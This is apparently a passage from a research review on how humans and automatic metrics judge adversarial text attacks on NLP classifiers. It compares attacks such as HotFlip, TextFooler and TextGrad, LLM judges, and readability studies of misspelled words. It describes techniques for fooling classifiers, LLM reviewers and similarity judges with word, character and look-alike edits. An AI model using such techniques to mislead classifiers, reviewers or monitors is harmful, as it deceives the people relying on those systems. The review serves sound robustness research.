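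A fairer comparison would use the answers people gave when they saw only the altered text. The paper reports that they found errors in 38.9% of these texts, but this may instead be the share they found free of errors. The question was "Does the text respect grammar rules?", so "yes" meant that the grammar was fine. That reading would explain several odd results. BERT-Attack had the lowest figure on this question (23.7%) but the highest share of introduced errors (55.4%), while another attack, CLARE, had the highest figure and the lowest share. People also seemed to find fewer errors as more words changed, while LanguageTool found more. Under that reading, both found more errors as more words changed, though LanguageTool still missed many of the errors that people noticed.

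### Language models as judges

A large language model can answer the same questions as a human judge, such as whether two texts mean the same thing. *Eliciting Intrinsic Hallucinations in LLMs via Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Attacks* (Sharma, Formento and Lomuscio, 2026) tested such a judge in detail. The paper's attacks reword a question so that a model's answer no longer fits the passage supplied with the question. The judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, had to decide whether the original and reworded questions implied each other and had the same correct answer.

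Two people applied the same instructions to 150 examples. Sharma and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa,

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the share of examples on which two judges agree and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The model's kappa was 0.68 with one person and 0.64 with the other, and the two people's kappa with each other was 0.63. On this task, the model was about as good a substitute for either person as the other person was.

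The model still makes many individual errors. One person rejected about 18% of the pairs it had accepted, and the other rejected about 11%. In one published success, the original question asked for the best description of a disease in Tasmanian devils. The new version asks what "modern biological classification best fits an organism" that spreads through contact, which sounds like a request for a species.

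The judge was much stricter than embedding similarity. Sharma and colleagues adapted GCG, the gradient attack on tokens, to replace words in the question, and they allowed only edits above a chosen cosine similarity. With minimums from 0.75 to 0.95, the judge rejected 85% to 100% of the edits that had fooled the model under attack. At 0.99, it rejected 75% for one model and 80% for the other. Sharma and colleagues report 60% and 67% at 0.99, but as shares of all the questions, including those on which the attack had failed. Judging by the fractions, the tests seem to have used only 12 to 15 questions each, so the percentages are rough. The judge's errors could explain some of the rejections, but are unlikely to explain most of them.

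*D-Judge* (2026) found a similar advantage for using a natural language inference model to check whether the original and the rewrite imply each other. People decided whether each of 100 rewritten chatbot answers gave as much actionable information as the original. The two-way check matched their decisions better than embedding similarity did, and people agreed with it on 90% of the rewrites it accepted.

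A judge becomes less trustworthy when the attack uses its scores to choose edits. *From Insight to Exploit* (Sultana, Rashid and colleagues, 2025) used language models to rewrite spam, hate speech and fake news until a classifier failed and a second model rated the new text as similar enough to the original. With Llama 3 70B as both rewriter and judge, the simpler of the two attacks succeeded on 74% of spam text messages, compared with 64% for the more elaborate one. But when the researchers read the simpler attack's texts, they found that many were much shorter and kept only fragments of the original message, even though the judge had given them high scores. Some fake-news rewrites added invented scenarios and also passed. The researchers recommend GPT-4o as a better judge, but they don't report how often either model agrees with people.

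Agreement with human ratings also depends on what the judge has to decide. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) examined judges that rate how harmful a chatbot's answers are after an attack, and found no consistent relationship between a single judge's scores and human ratings. Rating harmfulness is different from deciding whether an edit preserved the meaning, but attacks can distort the texts in both cases. The survey *Reference-free Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation* adds that small changes to a judge's instructions can alter its ratings, and that companies often update the underlying models. A kappa of 0.68 therefore applies to one model with one set of instructions, and researchers who change either need to compare the judge with human ratings again.

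## At what point does the altered text become unreadable?

Attacks usually have to make heavier edits to fool a classifier on many texts than on a few easy ones, so a fair comparison of text quality needs attacks of similar strength. Xu and colleagues tuned each of six attacks to lower a classifier's accuracy on Yelp restaurant reviews to roughly 90%, 80% and 70%, and then scored the altered texts.

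The researchers increased the size of the noise for gradient sign noise, gradient value noise and DeepFool. For HotFlip and TextFooler, they raised the number of words the attack could replace from one to seven. The attack by Tsai and colleagues uses noise to find replacements and makes them one at a time, so the researchers adjusted both the noise size and the number of replacements.

The table shows the results on short reviews for an LSTM with an attention layer, which gives more weight to the most informative words. This classifier labelled 96.8% of the unaltered reviews correctly. Each cell lists BLEU, which measures word overlap with the original, followed by the classifier's accuracy under attack.

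| Attack | Mildest level | Middle level | Strongest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient sign noise | 34.6 (93.0%) | 15.4 (88.7%) | 2.7 (72.7%) |
| Gradient value noise | 29.1 (93.4%) | 7.6 (83.9%) | 4.6 (77.8%) |
| DeepFool | 20.1 (94.7%) | 13.4 (86.8%) | 3.1 (72.1%) |
| Tsai and colleagues | 64.7 (91.7%) | 48.3 (83.8%) | 41.2 (75.3%) |
| HotFlip | 92.6 (92.5%) | 85.6 (80.3%) | 80.0 (75.3%) |
| TextFooler | none | 92.6 (86.5%) | 88.5 (73.6%) |

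TextFooler has no result at the mildest level because a single replacement already lowered accuracy by about ten points. The levels are only roughly comparable across attacks. At the middle level, HotFlip lowered accuracy to 80.3% and gradient sign noise only to 88.7%, which makes HotFlip's much higher BLEU more impressive.

We can turn these scores into a rough share of changed words. If an attack replaces a share $p$ of the words at random places, a run of $k$ words stays intact with probability $(1-p)^k$. BLEU takes the geometric mean over runs of one to four words, so

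$$\text{BLEU} \approx \left[(1-p)(1-p)^2(1-p)^3(1-p)^4\right]^{1/4} = (1-p)^{2.5}.$$

By this estimate, HotFlip replaced about one, two and three words at the three levels, in reviews that average 34 words. The first figure is right, since Xu and colleagues allowed HotFlip only one replacement at the mildest level. Gradient sign noise replaced about 35%, 53% and 76% of the words. At the mildest level, it lowered accuracy by less than four points, even though it replaced about a third of the words in the reviews that fooled the classifier.

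Acceptability, which measures how ordinary a text is to a language model, can improve as the attacks get stronger, although Xu and colleagues say that all the scores get worse. For gradient value noise, it improved from −17.7 at the mildest level to −9.3 at the strongest, while BLEU fell from 29.1 to 4.6. This may be because heavily garbled text repeats the same few words, which makes it easy for a language model to predict.

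### Why noise spoils the text so early

Gradient sign noise moves every word equally far, so by the time it replaces an influential word, it has usually replaced many unimportant ones too. Those extra replacements damage the sentence without doing much to fool the classifier.

HotFlip replaces one word at a time and checks the classifier's label after each replacement. A higher limit on replacements lets it change another word in the reviews that are still classified correctly, but the reviews that already fool the classifier don't have to become any harder to read.

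The damage from scattered replacements also compounds, because readers use the words around a strange word to guess what belongs there. With 35% of the words replaced, only about 18% of four-word runs are intact, and with 76% replaced, almost none are. Three replacements in a 34-word review leave about two thirds of these runs intact.

The results for Tsai and colleagues' attack fit this explanation. It also starts from noisy embeddings, but its BLEU at the strongest level is 41.2, far above that of the attacks that round every word at once.

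### Longer reviews and other classifiers

Xu and colleagues repeated the comparison on Yelp reviews averaging 82 words. HotFlip's BLEU rose from 92.6 to 96.4 at the mildest level and from 80.0 to 93.8 at the strongest. They suggest that a longer text gives the attack more chances to find a vulnerable spot.

Much of the improvement comes from text length, since replacing one word lowers BLEU less in a longer text. One replacement in the middle of a text gives a BLEU of about 92 if the text has 34 words and 97 if it has 82, which accounts for the whole difference at the mildest level. At the strongest level, three replacements in 82 words would give about 91. The actual score of 93.8 corresponds to about two replacements, for a similar loss of accuracy, so the attack seems to have found better positions for replacing words.

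Longer reviews did not help gradient sign noise, which changes a share of the words regardless of length. Its BLEU at the mildest level was only 13.8 on these reviews, although it had also lowered accuracy slightly more. Tsai and colleagues' attack also did worse on the longer reviews, with a BLEU of 51.2. Xu and colleagues attribute this to the larger training set, 2 million reviews instead of 407,000, but the datasets also differ in review length, so the comparison can't separate the two effects.

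They also conclude that convolutional networks are more vulnerable than LSTMs, partly because noise attacks on the convolutional network produced better text. At the mildest level, text altered with gradient sign noise had a BLEU score of 65.9 for the convolutional network, compared with 34.6 and 30.0 for the two LSTMs. This comparison favors the attack on the convolutional network, because the noise lowered that network's accuracy by only two points, from 94.3%, compared with four and six points for the LSTMs. At the middle level, acceptability was worse for the convolutional network, at −35.2 compared with −28.9 for the LSTM in the table.

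The evidence from HotFlip is stronger. At the strongest level, HotFlip reached a BLEU of 84.7 against the convolutional network, and 80.0 and 78.7 against the LSTMs. But TextFooler did not lower the convolutional network's accuracy much below 87% at any setting, while it lowered the accuracy of both LSTMs to between 70% and 74%. Which classifier is more vulnerable therefore depends on the attack.

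Gradient value noise, which is uneven, had a BLEU of 89.0 against the convolutional network at the mildest level, much better than gradient sign noise. This may be because a convolutional network often keeps only the strongest response of each filter, so most of the gradient reaches just a few words. Both LSTMs average over all positions in a text, which spreads the gradient more widely.

### Which altered letters slow a reader down

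Xu and colleagues tested only word edits, because a word-level model usually treats a misspelling as UNK, the token for unknown words. Research on the psychology of reading provides better evidence about character edits.

In *Raeding wrods with jubmled lettres*, Rayner, White and colleagues (2006) tracked the eye movements of 30 students reading sentences in which about 40% of the words had two neighbouring letters swapped. The students read normal sentences at 255 words per minute. Their speed fell to 227 when the swaps were inside the words ("probelm"), 189 at the end ("problme") and 163 at the beginning ("rpoblem"). They answered questions about the sentences accurately, but half said they hadn't understood a few words.

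Replacing letters hurts readability more than swapping them. Rayner and colleagues summarize a 1975 experiment that measured how much replaced letters slowed reading.

| Place in the word | Similar-looking letters | Dissimilar letters |
|---|---|---|
| Beginning | "qroblem", 2.5 times | "fyoblem", 4 times |
| Inside | "pncblem", 2 times | "prkylem", 3 times |
| End | "problnc", 2 times | "problky", 3 times |

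Comprehension suffered in every case except "pncblem".

Warrington, McGowan and colleagues (2019), in *Effects of Adult Aging on Letter Position Coding in Reading*, repeated the test of swapped letters with 20 younger and 20 older adults. The sentences averaged 11 words, of which about four were altered. Average comprehension was 94%, and when the participants later circled the words they couldn't understand, 31 of the 40 circled none of the words with swapped letters. They did circle about nine in ten random strings such as "eoynam". However, the participants knew in advance that some letters might be mixed up, whereas people reading adversarial text usually have no warning.

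Agrawal, Hari and Arun (2020), in *A compositional neural code in high-level visual cortex*, offer a visual explanation. People took longer to spot "FOGRET" among copies of "FORGET" than to spot "OFRGET", so a swap in the middle changes a word's appearance less than a swap at the edge. In their model, an artificial neuron responds to the two-letter string AB with

$$r_{AB} = w_1 r_A + w_2 r_B,$$

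where $r_A$ and $r_B$ are its responses to the single letters and the weights depend on position. Swapping the letters changes the response by $(w_1 - w_2)(r_A - r_B)$, while replacing B with C changes it by $w_2(r_B - r_C)$. The fitted weights differed by only 0.07 on average, so a swap makes little difference. A replacement makes little difference only if the new letter looks like the old one.

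Keeping each word's first and last letters in place isn't enough to keep text readable, although a popular 2003 email, written in jumbled words, claimed it was. The MRC Cognition and Brain Sciences Unit's *The 'Cambridge email'* gives the counterexample "rrceaesh at the Citonogin and Brian Scenecis Uint", which follows the same rule but is much harder to read. The email was easy to read because its short words were intact, most of its swaps involved neighbouring letters, and the next word was often predictable. It also didn't turn one word into another, whereas the counterexample turns "Brain" into "Brian". HotFlip's rule against creating real words helps readers in the same way.

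HotFlip otherwise does not account for ease of reading. Most of its edits replace a letter, regardless of its position in the word or what the new letter looks like. Ebrahimi and colleagues list "llps" for "Alps" and "owered" for "lowered", both altered at the beginning. But HotFlip typically alters only one letter in about every fourth word, while the altered words in the 1975 examples mostly have two wrong letters. HotFlip's texts are therefore probably slow to read but still understandable.

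Random character edits usually have to damage the text more to fool a model. In *From Hero to Zéroe*, Eger and Benz (2020) tested RoBERTa on texts altered by ten kinds of edit and found that its performance fell roughly in line with the number of characters changed. One of the most harmful edits was shuffling all the letters of a word, which turned "Adversarial attacks" into "idaAasvrler tstkaac". They considered this unrealistic because people couldn't read it either, although they didn't test any of the edits on readers.

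Look-alike characters are the main exception. Eger and Benz's lowest setting, which replaced roughly one letter in 25 with a look-alike, lowered RoBERTa's performance on natural language inference by more than 40 percentage points. In *Text Processing Like Humans Do* (2019), six people tried to recover sentences containing such characters. Even at a disturbance level of 80%, they got at least 93% of the characters right on average, though numbers were harder to recover.

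### Text that is easy to read but misleading

Readers can't understand text that is too badly misspelled, but they know that something is wrong and seldom mistake it for a different message. Sperduti (2025) argues in *Typoglycemia under the Hood* that scrambling the inner letters makes relatively few English words indistinguishable from each other, and that these words, such as "form" and "from", tend to occur in very different contexts.

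Changing a word can leave a text easy to read but alter its meaning. In one example from *Adversarial Texts with Gradient Methods*, the attack altered only 1.5% of a news item about vermin eating China's grain stocks, changing "grain stocks" to "gas stocks". The sentence is still grammatical and readable, but it is no longer about grain, which was the correct label.

With more replacements, a text can become both garbled and misleading. In a review with 9.3% of its words changed, "still gives you an eerie feeling" became "not gives you considered unnerving feeling". In the newswire item that had about a fifth of its words replaced, one clause reads "stated to single second extension of two dates cost the final part". Most readers would stumble there, but they would be less likely to notice that a date further on had changed from July 31 to July 29.

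Later word attacks that use language models to choose replacements have the same problem. *Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack* reports a manual check of its examples, nearly all made against an adversarially trained RoBERTa model. Only 7% kept their meaning, 63% had a different meaning and 30% were nonsense. The paper attributes the changed meanings to replacements that fit the sentence but may be antonyms, and suggests that deleting words caused much of the nonsense.

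Word edits don't always look normal either. In *Character-Level Perturbations Disrupt LLM Watermarks* (2025), people rated the quality of unedited texts at 2.63 on average, compared with 2.24 for texts with character edits and 1.26 for texts with token edits.

Automatic scores can still be higher for word edits than for character edits. *Breaking the Reviewer* (2025) measured edits to scientific papers that were meant to make a language model review them wrongly. Character attacks changed less than 1% of the text and had BERTScores above 0.97. Word attacks changed about 7% to 14% and scored slightly higher, above 0.98. These scores can't show which papers still made the same claims.

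### Is there a safe amount of change?

No single limit on the amount of change holds across these studies, partly because they measure change in different units. HotFlip, for example, changes about 4% of the characters on average, which alters about 25% of the words.

The same nominal setting can change a text by different amounts depending on the type of noise. *When Noise Fabricates Bias* (2026) added several kinds of noise to 3,822 responses. At the highest setting, typing errors affected 76% of the tokens, while punctuation noise affected only 26%. For punctuation noise, the character-level distance from the original even fell between a setting of 0.7 and the maximum, because deleting all the punctuation shortened the text and made it more similar to the original again.

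Even within single words, the number of changed letters is a poor guide to legibility. In *Learning the Legibility of Visual Text Perturbations*, Seth, Stureborg and colleagues (2023) replaced letters with look-alikes from many scripts and asked crowd workers which of two versions of a word was easier to read, if either. A simple model predicted whether a version was legible from the share of letters replaced and how far down the list of look-alikes each replacement came. It was right 68% of the time, compared with 51% for always answering "legible". A model given images of the words was right 87% of the time.

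Seth and colleagues conclude that legibility is not a simple function of these two settings, although the settings correctly predicted 74% of the time which of two versions was easier to read. The workers saw each word without a surrounding sentence to help them guess it, so the results probably underestimate what people can read in practice.

For a given attack on a given dataset, fewer changes generally mean better text. *LBA* (2026) gives results for HQA-Attack, a black-box attack on BERT, at three query limits. On one dataset, the share of the text that the attack changed fell from 25.2% to 14.4% across the three limits. Perplexity fell from 344 to 208, the average number of added grammatical errors fell from 2.3 to 1.5, and similarity to the original rose from 0.76 to 0.87.

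On a second dataset, perplexity fell from 585 to 293 as the share of changed text dropped from 33.7% to 14.9%. On the first dataset, it was 208 with about 15% of the text changed. The original texts may also have differed in perplexity, so researchers who set a limit on the share of changed text need to check it on their own texts. Even a very low limit on word edits can let the meaning change, as in the film review whose rating went from 4/10 to 7/10.

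## How have people rated examples made by gradient attacks?

In most human studies of gradient attacks, people classify original and altered texts, and the researchers check how often their labels match the official ones. If accuracy is about the same on both, the altered texts count as valid. This test reveals little about readability or naturalness, because people can label a text correctly even if they struggle to read it or think nobody would write that way.

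### Labelling misspelled news items

Ebrahimi and colleagues tested HotFlip's character edits on paid workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk. They took 600 AG News items that their classifier had labelled correctly, 150 from each of the four topics, and altered half of them so that the classifier mislabelled every altered item. At least three workers labelled each item. The workers' median accuracy was 87.49% on the unaltered items and 85.71% on the altered ones.

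Edits that lowered the classifier's accuracy from 100% to 0% therefore lowered the workers' accuracy by about two points. The size of this drop is uncertain because the two halves contained different items. With 300 items in each half, chance alone could easily produce a difference of two or three points, so the true drop may be as small as zero or perhaps as large as five points. The workers also disagreed with the official label of about one unaltered item in eight, so the edits probably didn't cause most of their errors on the altered items.

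Ebrahimi and colleagues conclude that their character edits rarely alter the meaning of a sentence, but their experiment supports only the narrower claim that the edits rarely alter the topic. If an edit changed a reported profit to a loss, the item would still belong under Business, so the workers' labels could not have revealed the change. HotFlip's rule against creating real words makes such a change unlikely. Ebrahimi and colleagues did not ask people to judge their 41 word-level examples.

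A second test on AG News gave nearly the same result. *Greedy Attack and Gumbel Attack* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2018) introduced Gumbel Attack, which trains a separate network to choose which positions to edit and what to put there. Training uses the target classifier's gradients, but the trained network can alter new texts without them. In the 2020 journal version, changing ten characters per item lowered the accuracy of a character-level convolutional network by 46 percentage points. Crowd workers labelled 200 items that the attack had altered successfully, with 93.3% accuracy on the originals and 91.2% on the altered versions.

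*Character-level White-Box Adversarial Attacks against Transformers via Attachable Subwords Substitution* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2022) reports a larger drop. The attack edits characters to fool models that read subword tokens. It uses the gradient to pick the most influential words, splits each into at least three pieces and searches for replacements for the middle pieces. Penalties discourage replacements that look different from the original pieces or differ in length. In the published examples, "economy" becomes "econ0my", and a text about the Steelers contains the phrase "still robk with six riigs". BERT's accuracy on AG News fell from 95.1% to 3.2% after an average of 17.3 single-character edits per item.

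Three people judged 100 sentences from each of four datasets. Their accuracy fell from 90.3% to 80.8% on AG News and from 91.2% to 82.2% on Yelp reviews. Liu and colleagues say the examples preserve their labels, since the judges still labelled most of them correctly. That seems generous, because a drop of nine or ten points means the edits misled the judges on about one in ten of the texts they would otherwise have labelled correctly.

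The number of edits probably explains much of the gap between this result and HotFlip's. Liu and colleagues' attack made nearly twice as many edits as Gumbel Attack, partly because its loss drives further changes until the wrong label leads by a set margin. On their other two datasets, the judges labeled phrases within short requests, such as the city in a question about flights. The attack made about two edits per phrase there, and the judges' scores fell by only 2.7 and 4.2 points.

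### Noticing the edits

Liang and colleagues asked 23 students at their university to label 20 texts each and to mark any place that looked artificially modified. Half of the texts contained changes, and the students did not know which. They labelled 94.2% of the originals and 94.8% of the changed texts correctly, a difference of about one answer in 230. They marked 240 places, but only 12 matched one of the 594 changes.

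The students were suspicious enough to mark about ten places each, but only 5% of their marks hit a change, which is hardly better than guessing. One of the paper's sample texts has 70 words. If the students' texts were about that long, each student read about 1,400 words containing 26 changes. Random marks would then have hit a change about 2% of the time if every change covered one word, and more often if some changes were whole inserted sentences.

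They found only 2% of the changes, but that figure slightly overstates how well the changes were hidden. With 240 marks for 594 changes, even perfect marking would have found only 40%. Some changes were also removals, which left nothing to mark.

Liu and colleagues got very different results when they asked judges to find and correct the altered words. The judges identified 93.4% of them on AG News and corrected 82.4%. On Yelp, they identified 92.4% and corrected 83.1%. Unlike the students, these judges knew from the start that the texts contained edits. The students were also at a Chinese university and presumably reading in a second language, which makes odd wording harder to notice.

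The main reason for the difference, though, is that a person wrote Liang and colleagues' edits. For an encyclopedia entry about a Korean pop record, they searched the web for the record company's name together with phrases typical of the Company class. They found a suitable fact on Wikipedia and inserted "an entertainment company founded in 1996 in Seoul, South Korea" after the name. The classifier's output changed from 99.9% Album to 94.0% Company. The addition is relevant, grammatical and factual, so a reader has no reason to mark it.

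The gradient was used only to suggest the phrases and where to put them, so the students' results show how well a careful writer can hide such phrases, but are weak evidence about text that an attack writes without a person's help. Readers would have noticed the automatic changes to the motorcycle entry immediately.

### Replacing words in reviews

Word edits misled human judges more often than the character edits in the HotFlip and Gumbel tests. When Gumbel Attack changed two words in each IMDB review, crowd workers' accuracy fell from 83.3% to 75.8%. These reviews average 326 words, so the attack changed less than 1% of the words.

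Yang and colleagues also compared several attacks that kept changing words until the classifier's label changed. Five workers labelled each review as positive, negative or neutral. The researchers counted a review as having misled people if the majority chose neutral or the wrong label, or if there was no majority.

One of these attacks, Saliency FGSM, picks the words with the largest gradients and replaces each with the word most nearly in the direction of the gradient's signs. It changed an average of 9.2 words per review, and the workers' accuracy was 80.7%, compared with 89.0% on the originals. Greedy Attack uses no gradients and tries candidate edits on the classifier. It changed only 2.1 words on average, and the workers' accuracy was 84.4%.

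Yang and colleagues attribute Greedy Attack's better result to its small number of changes. This is plausible, but the number of changes does not explain the rest of their results. DeepWordBug, which also doesn't use gradients, changed 25.8 words per review, yet the workers did slightly better on its texts (81.6%) than on Saliency FGSM's.

Xu and colleagues asked about more than the label. They used short Yelp reviews altered to fool the LSTM with attention, at the mildest and strongest of their three settings. For each attack and setting, they chose 50 examples, half of which had changed the classifier's output from positive to negative and half the reverse. Crowd workers answered three questions:

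- whether the altered review was a good paraphrase of the original;
- how natural it read;
- whether its sentiment was positive, negative or impossible to tell.

Workers saw the original only for the paraphrase question. They also answered the other two questions about 50 unaltered reviews. To exclude careless workers, the researchers required a score of 80% on a ten-question quiz and put one control question on every later page.

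At the mild setting, raters found HotFlip's single-word replacements almost as natural as the originals, but poor paraphrases of them. For example, replacing "awesome" with "awful" in a review would keep it natural but change its meaning. At the strong setting, HotFlip's texts also became less natural. TextFooler scored better than HotFlip on both naturalness and paraphrase quality. Its texts were even rated slightly more natural than the originals, but with 50 texts in each group, that difference could easily be chance.

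Xu and colleagues conclude that the attacks in a way "cheat" by simply reversing the sentiment of the review. They write that all the attacks sacrifice the original sentiment to become stronger. This is a little hard to reconcile with their statement that, for the two better attacks, agreement with the original label rose from the mild setting to the strong one. TextFooler had no results at the mild setting against this classifier, so that statement is presumably based on HotFlip.

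The rise may have occurred because the two settings select different reviews. The few reviews on which HotFlip succeeded with a single replacement probably depended on one word for their sentiment, so replacing that word changed the sentiment for people too. With more replacements, the attack also succeeds on reviews that express their sentiment in several places, and people can still rely on the words that remain. The rise could also be due to chance, since the samples are small.

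Paraphrasing may avoid some of these reversals. In *Discrete Adversarial Attacks and Submodular Optimization with Applications to Text Classification*, Lei, Wu and colleagues (2019) used the gradient to guide a greedy search over paraphrases of words and whole sentences. They report that the method kept the original meaning and syntax, according to human ratings.

Among gradient attacks, TextGrad has the lowest validity. Hou and colleagues compared it with BAE-R, a black-box attack that also takes its replacements from a masked language model. They chose 100 SST-2 sentences that both attacks had altered successfully, shuffled the 200 results and asked four annotators to label each one positive or negative. On average, the annotators gave the original label to 43.5% of TextGrad's sentences and 39.75% of BAE-R's.

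Hou and colleagues present this as a slight advantage for TextGrad. The difference is 15 answers out of 400, too few to settle which attack is better. Both figures are low, which is the more important result. If the edits had only made the sentences impossible to judge, annotators forced to choose between two labels would have agreed with the original label about half the time. A figure below 50% suggests that at least some sentences now clearly expressed the opposite sentiment, although with 100 sentences, 43.5% is not far enough below 50% to be sure.

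If the sample is typical, excluding the invalid examples lowers TextGrad's success rate against BERT on SST-2 from 93.5% to about 41%. Hou and colleagues call the evaluation preliminary. They report no labels for the unaltered sentences, so some of the disagreement may come from sentences that were ambiguous before the attack.

### Ratings of naturalness from 2025 and 2026

Many of the newer human ratings are of naturalness or grammar, and most of the attacks they cover do not use gradients to choose edits. An exception is Kalikman and colleagues' gradient search for sentences that are hard to translate. People rated the texts as less grammatical after the search.

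*Generating Adversarial Texts for Machine Translation via GRPO* (2026) uses reinforcement learning for a similar aim. Ten annotators used a slider from 1 to 100 to rate how likely a person would be to write each text. The rewrites scored about as well as the originals, or slightly better, on automatic measures of naturalness and grammar, but the annotators rated them somewhat worse on both. The researchers therefore treat the automatic scores as diagnostic aids, not as estimates of human judgement.

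Studies also divide up the questions differently. For *Q-FAKER* (2025), an attack that never queries its target, four people gave separate judgments of each text's label, preservation of meaning and naturalness. *Unveiling the Vulnerability of Graph-LLMs* (2025) had three trained students give a single mark from 1 to 5 for coherence, fluency and grammar. On that scale, a 3 means a clear meaning with occasional errors, and a 2 means frequent errors that hinder understanding. Neither description fits a headline that has many misspellings but that everyone can still understand.

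A single score can hide large differences between how well a text preserves meaning and how fluent it is. In the evaluation for *LBA*, the language model GPT-4o judged texts made by HQA-Attack. Across datasets, the texts scored 62% to 93% for preserving meaning and 13% to 50% for fluency.

### From almost no harm to less than half valid

The table shows how often people gave the official label in each study.

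| Study | Texts | Edits | Originals | Altered texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liang and colleagues | 20 texts per student | phrases and misspellings, by hand | 94.2% | 94.8% |
| Ebrahimi and colleagues, HotFlip | AG News | characters | 87.5% | 85.7% |
| Yang and colleagues, Gumbel Attack | AG News | ten characters | 93.3% | 91.2% |
| Liu and colleagues | AG News | characters | 90.3% | 80.8% |
| Liu and colleagues | Yelp | characters | 91.2% | 82.2% |
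| Yang and colleagues, Gumbel Attack | IMDB | two words | 83.3% | 75.8% |
| Yang and colleagues, Saliency FGSM | IMDB | 9.2 words | 89.0% | 80.7% |
| Xu and colleagues, HotFlip | short Yelp reviews | words | generally right | less often right |
| Hou and colleagues, TextGrad | SST-2 | words | no baseline | 43.5% |

The drop within a row is more informative than the difference between rows because the studies count answers differently. A majority vote hides individual workers' mistakes, and a neutral option creates errors that a forced choice would not. Even the results of Yang and colleagues' two tests on unaltered IMDB reviews differ by 5.7 points, which is nearly as large as the drops the attacks caused.

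These differences in method are too small to explain TextGrad's 43.5%. Part of the explanation is that readers can work out the original word from a misspelling but not from a replacement. Text length also matters. In one favourable IMDB review, Greedy Attack changed "fantastic cast" to "unconvincing cast", but the review stays positive because the reviewer still recommends the film as one to cheer the reader up. The same edit could decide the label in SST-2, where each text is a short sentence.

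The task also affects how easily an attack changes the label a human reader would give. An attack would have to replace most of what a World item is about to make a reader label it Sports. Sentiment labels are opposites, so changing a single adjective is often enough to change a reader's label.

Judging only successful attacks makes changes of meaning look more common than they are. Suppose an attack edits 100 sentences and reverses the meaning of 30. A good classifier follows the new meaning in 27 of these, and all 27 count as successes because the prediction changed. If the classifier also misreads 21 of the 70 sentences whose meaning survived, the attack has 48 successes, and 44% of them are valid. On the same edited sentences, a more robust classifier that misreads only 7 of the 70 leaves 34 successes, and 21% of them are valid. A low share of valid examples can therefore come partly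 from a classifier that is hard to fool, as well as from an attack that writes bad text.

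## Why do larger human studies find more faults?

Adding raters makes an average more precise but does not raise or lower it, so the number of raters alone cannot explain why larger studies find more faults than the tests run by attack authors. Morris and colleagues and Dyrmishi and colleagues re-examined attacks published by others. They asked stricter questions, and the texts they chose were often short and heavily edited.

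### Asking about meaning instead of the label

For Morris and colleagues, a successful adversarial example has to fool the model and also meet whichever of four constraints the situation calls for:

- semantics: the altered text means the same as the original;
- grammaticality: the edit does not make the grammar worse;
- overlap: the two texts share most of their characters, for example within a maximum edit distance;
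- non-suspicion: nothing suggests to a reader that someone has modified the text.

The semantics constraint is usually stricter than validity, since an edit can change a text's meaning without changing its correct label. A positive restaurant review, for example, can lose its complaint about the parking and still be positive. The reverse can happen if the task is to tell Modern English from Early Modern English, where changing "why" to "wherefore" keeps the meaning but changes the label. For sentiment and topics, though, a study in which people judge meaning will generally find more faults than one in which they judge only the label, even on the same texts.

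The wording of the question also matters, because shared words inflate ratings of how "similar" two texts are. TextFooler changed a critic's "riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" to a "baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". Ten of the sentence's 13 words stayed the same, but it was no longer positive. Amazon Mechanical Turk nevertheless offers a ready-made form that asks for similarity ratings.

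Morris and colleagues showed raters the original and altered texts side by side, with the differences highlighted. Raters scored their agreement that the meaning was preserved from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), and the researchers required an average of at least 4. TextFooler averaged 3.28. A genetic attack, which repeatedly modifies a population of altered texts and keeps the best, averaged 2.70.

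The pass mark of 4 is a convention. The researchers did not have people rate harmless paraphrases on the same scale, and highlighting the differences may have made raters harsher. The raters also disagreed with each other, with only about five of the ten raters for each pair choosing the most common answer on average.

### Stricter limits and far fewer successes

To turn these judgements into automatic limits, Morris and colleagues also asked people whether replacing one word with another generally preserves a sentence's meaning. From the answers, they set a minimum cosine similarity of 0.9 between the embeddings of the old and new words, compared with TextFooler's usual 0.5. They then attacked BERT again, using TextFooler's search method with this limit, the 0.98 limit on sentence similarity and a grammar checker. SNLI and MNLI are datasets for natural language inference.

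| Dataset | Success rate before | Success rate after | Meaning rating before | Meaning rating after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 85.0% | 13.9% | 3.41 | 4.06 |
| Yelp | 93.2% | 5.3% | 3.05 | 3.94 |
| Rotten Tomatoes | 86.6% | 10.6% | 3.37 | 4.18 |
| SNLI | 94.5% | 7.2% | not rated | not rated |
| MNLI | 95.1% | 14.8% | not rated | not rated |

The success rate fell by 71 to 88 percentage points, and the Yelp texts still narrowly missed the pass mark. The limit on word similarity had the largest effect on the success rate. Removing it raised the rate on Rotten Tomatoes, a set of short film-review excerpts, from 10.6% to 52.9%. Removing the limit on sentence similarity raised the rate to 28.7%, and removing the grammar checker raised it only to 11.6%.

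Some of the surviving edits are excellent. Changing "film" to "films" in a review that advises readers to "skip the film" and buy the soundtrack made BERT classify the review as positive. But limits based on average ratings will also reject some harmless edits, so the low success rates don't show that BERT is robust to nearly every valid edit.

The looser limits had also distorted comparisons between attacks. TextFooler's reported success rate was higher than the genetic attack's because TextFooler accepted worse replacements. When Morris and colleagues gave both search methods the same limits, the genetic search succeeded slightly more often, with 95.0% against 91.1% under the loose limits and 12.0% against 10.6% under the strict ones.

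### Nine attacks and 378 participants

Dyrmishi and colleagues used nine word-replacement attacks to generate 25,283 successful adversarial examples against DistilBERT classifiers of IMDB, Rotten Tomatoes and Yelp reviews. BAE, BERT-Attack and CLARE take their replacements from a masked language model. FGA, IGA and PSO use evolutionary searches. FGA is a faster version of the genetic attack that Morris and colleagues tested. Kuleshov, PWWS and TextFooler use greedy searches.

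Of the 378 participants, 178 answered advertisements on LinkedIn, university networks and similar channels. The rest came from Prolific, a website that recruits paid participants. Each person first saw five altered and five unrelated original texts in random order, none longer than 50 words. They labelled each text positive or negative, judged its grammar and how clear its meaning was, and said whether a person had written it or a computer had altered it. If they suspected a computer, they marked the words they thought it had changed.

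They then saw four more altered texts and had to mark exactly as many words as the attack had changed. Finally, they compared those four texts with the originals and said whether the edits had added grammar errors or changed the meaning.

Participants gave the official label to 71.86% of the altered texts and 88.78% of the originals. They judged 60.33% of the altered texts and 21.43% of the originals to be computer-altered.

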